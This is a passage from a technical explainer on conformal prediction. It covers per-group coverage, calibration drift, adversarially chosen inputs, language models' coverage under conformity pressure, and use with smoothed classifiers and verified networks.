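A system can meet its average coverage target and still work badly for one group of inputs. If coverage is 93% for 95% of inputs and 33% for the other 5%, the overall figure is still 90%. Developers can calibrate each group separately, but a useful threshold for 99% coverage needs at least 99 examples from each group. The taxiing experiment had 825 calibration images for 15 states, or about 55 per state if they were evenly spread, so it could not have guaranteed 99% coverage for every state. Separate calibration also works only for groups that developers have thought to define.

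Calibration data can become outdated. *Available Guardrails* (2026) tested a system that answers only some requests and should decline those outside its scope. When out-of-scope requests rose to 30% of the total, only 75.3% of the system's answers were right under the old settings. Reweighting the calibration data to match the new mixture raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

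Changes in the right answers themselves are harder to correct, because the inputs look the same as before and reweighting can't help. At 5% severity, recalibrating with new labels brought the share of right answers back to 91.3%, but the system answered only about half as many requests. At 10%, the recalibrated system declined every request. Monitoring was also slow, detecting only 11.3% of changes at 2.5% severity within 2,000 checks.

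An attacker can also choose which inputs to send. Robust conformal prediction and proxy certificates assume that the original inputs come from the usual distribution and that the attacker alters each one slightly. An attacker who finds one image that the system gets wrong can send it unaltered a thousand times, and the error rate on those inputs will be 100%.

Attackers may also make changes that no small radius covers. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested four language models under pressure from unanimous wrong answers, with a separate threshold for each model and a target coverage of 90%. Coverage fell to about 61% for Qwen, 72% for Llama and 74% for Mistral, but stayed near 90% for Gemma.

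### Use with smoothed classifiers and verified networks

Ordinary conformal prediction needs only a model's outputs, so it works with both smoothed classifiers and verified networks. It also avoids some of the problems with rounding and software bugs, because the calibration scores come from the deployed program and already include the effects of both. Developers must use the same program and hardware for calibration and deployment, and a smoothed classifier must use the same number of noisy copies in both.

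Robust conformal prediction loses some of this advantage because it relies on certified bounds. If a bug makes a Lipschitz constant too small, the adjustment to the threshold will also be too small. Smoothing works with any model and can handle larger changes. Zargarbashi and colleagues put the radii for methods based on verifiers or Lipschitz bounds at around 0.02, compared with 0.25 for smoothing. Their method also gave smaller prediction sets on CIFAR-10 at those small radii, though they used a large vision transformer, which may explain part of the difference.

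Proxy certificates mainly help smoothed classifiers, whose certificates take a lot of computation. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs only one run per certificate, so a proxy would weaken the guarantee without saving computation. Proxies could in principle also help with slow verifiers, since the method accepts any sound certificate for the calibration images, but the proxy would still need random noise at each new input.

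Verified networks have an advantage when engineers can write the requirement as a formula. For example, a proof that a controller brakes at every listed distance and speed holds no matter how often each combination occurs, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing among them. But for photographs and text, labelled samples are usually the only evidence that either kind of system is correct.
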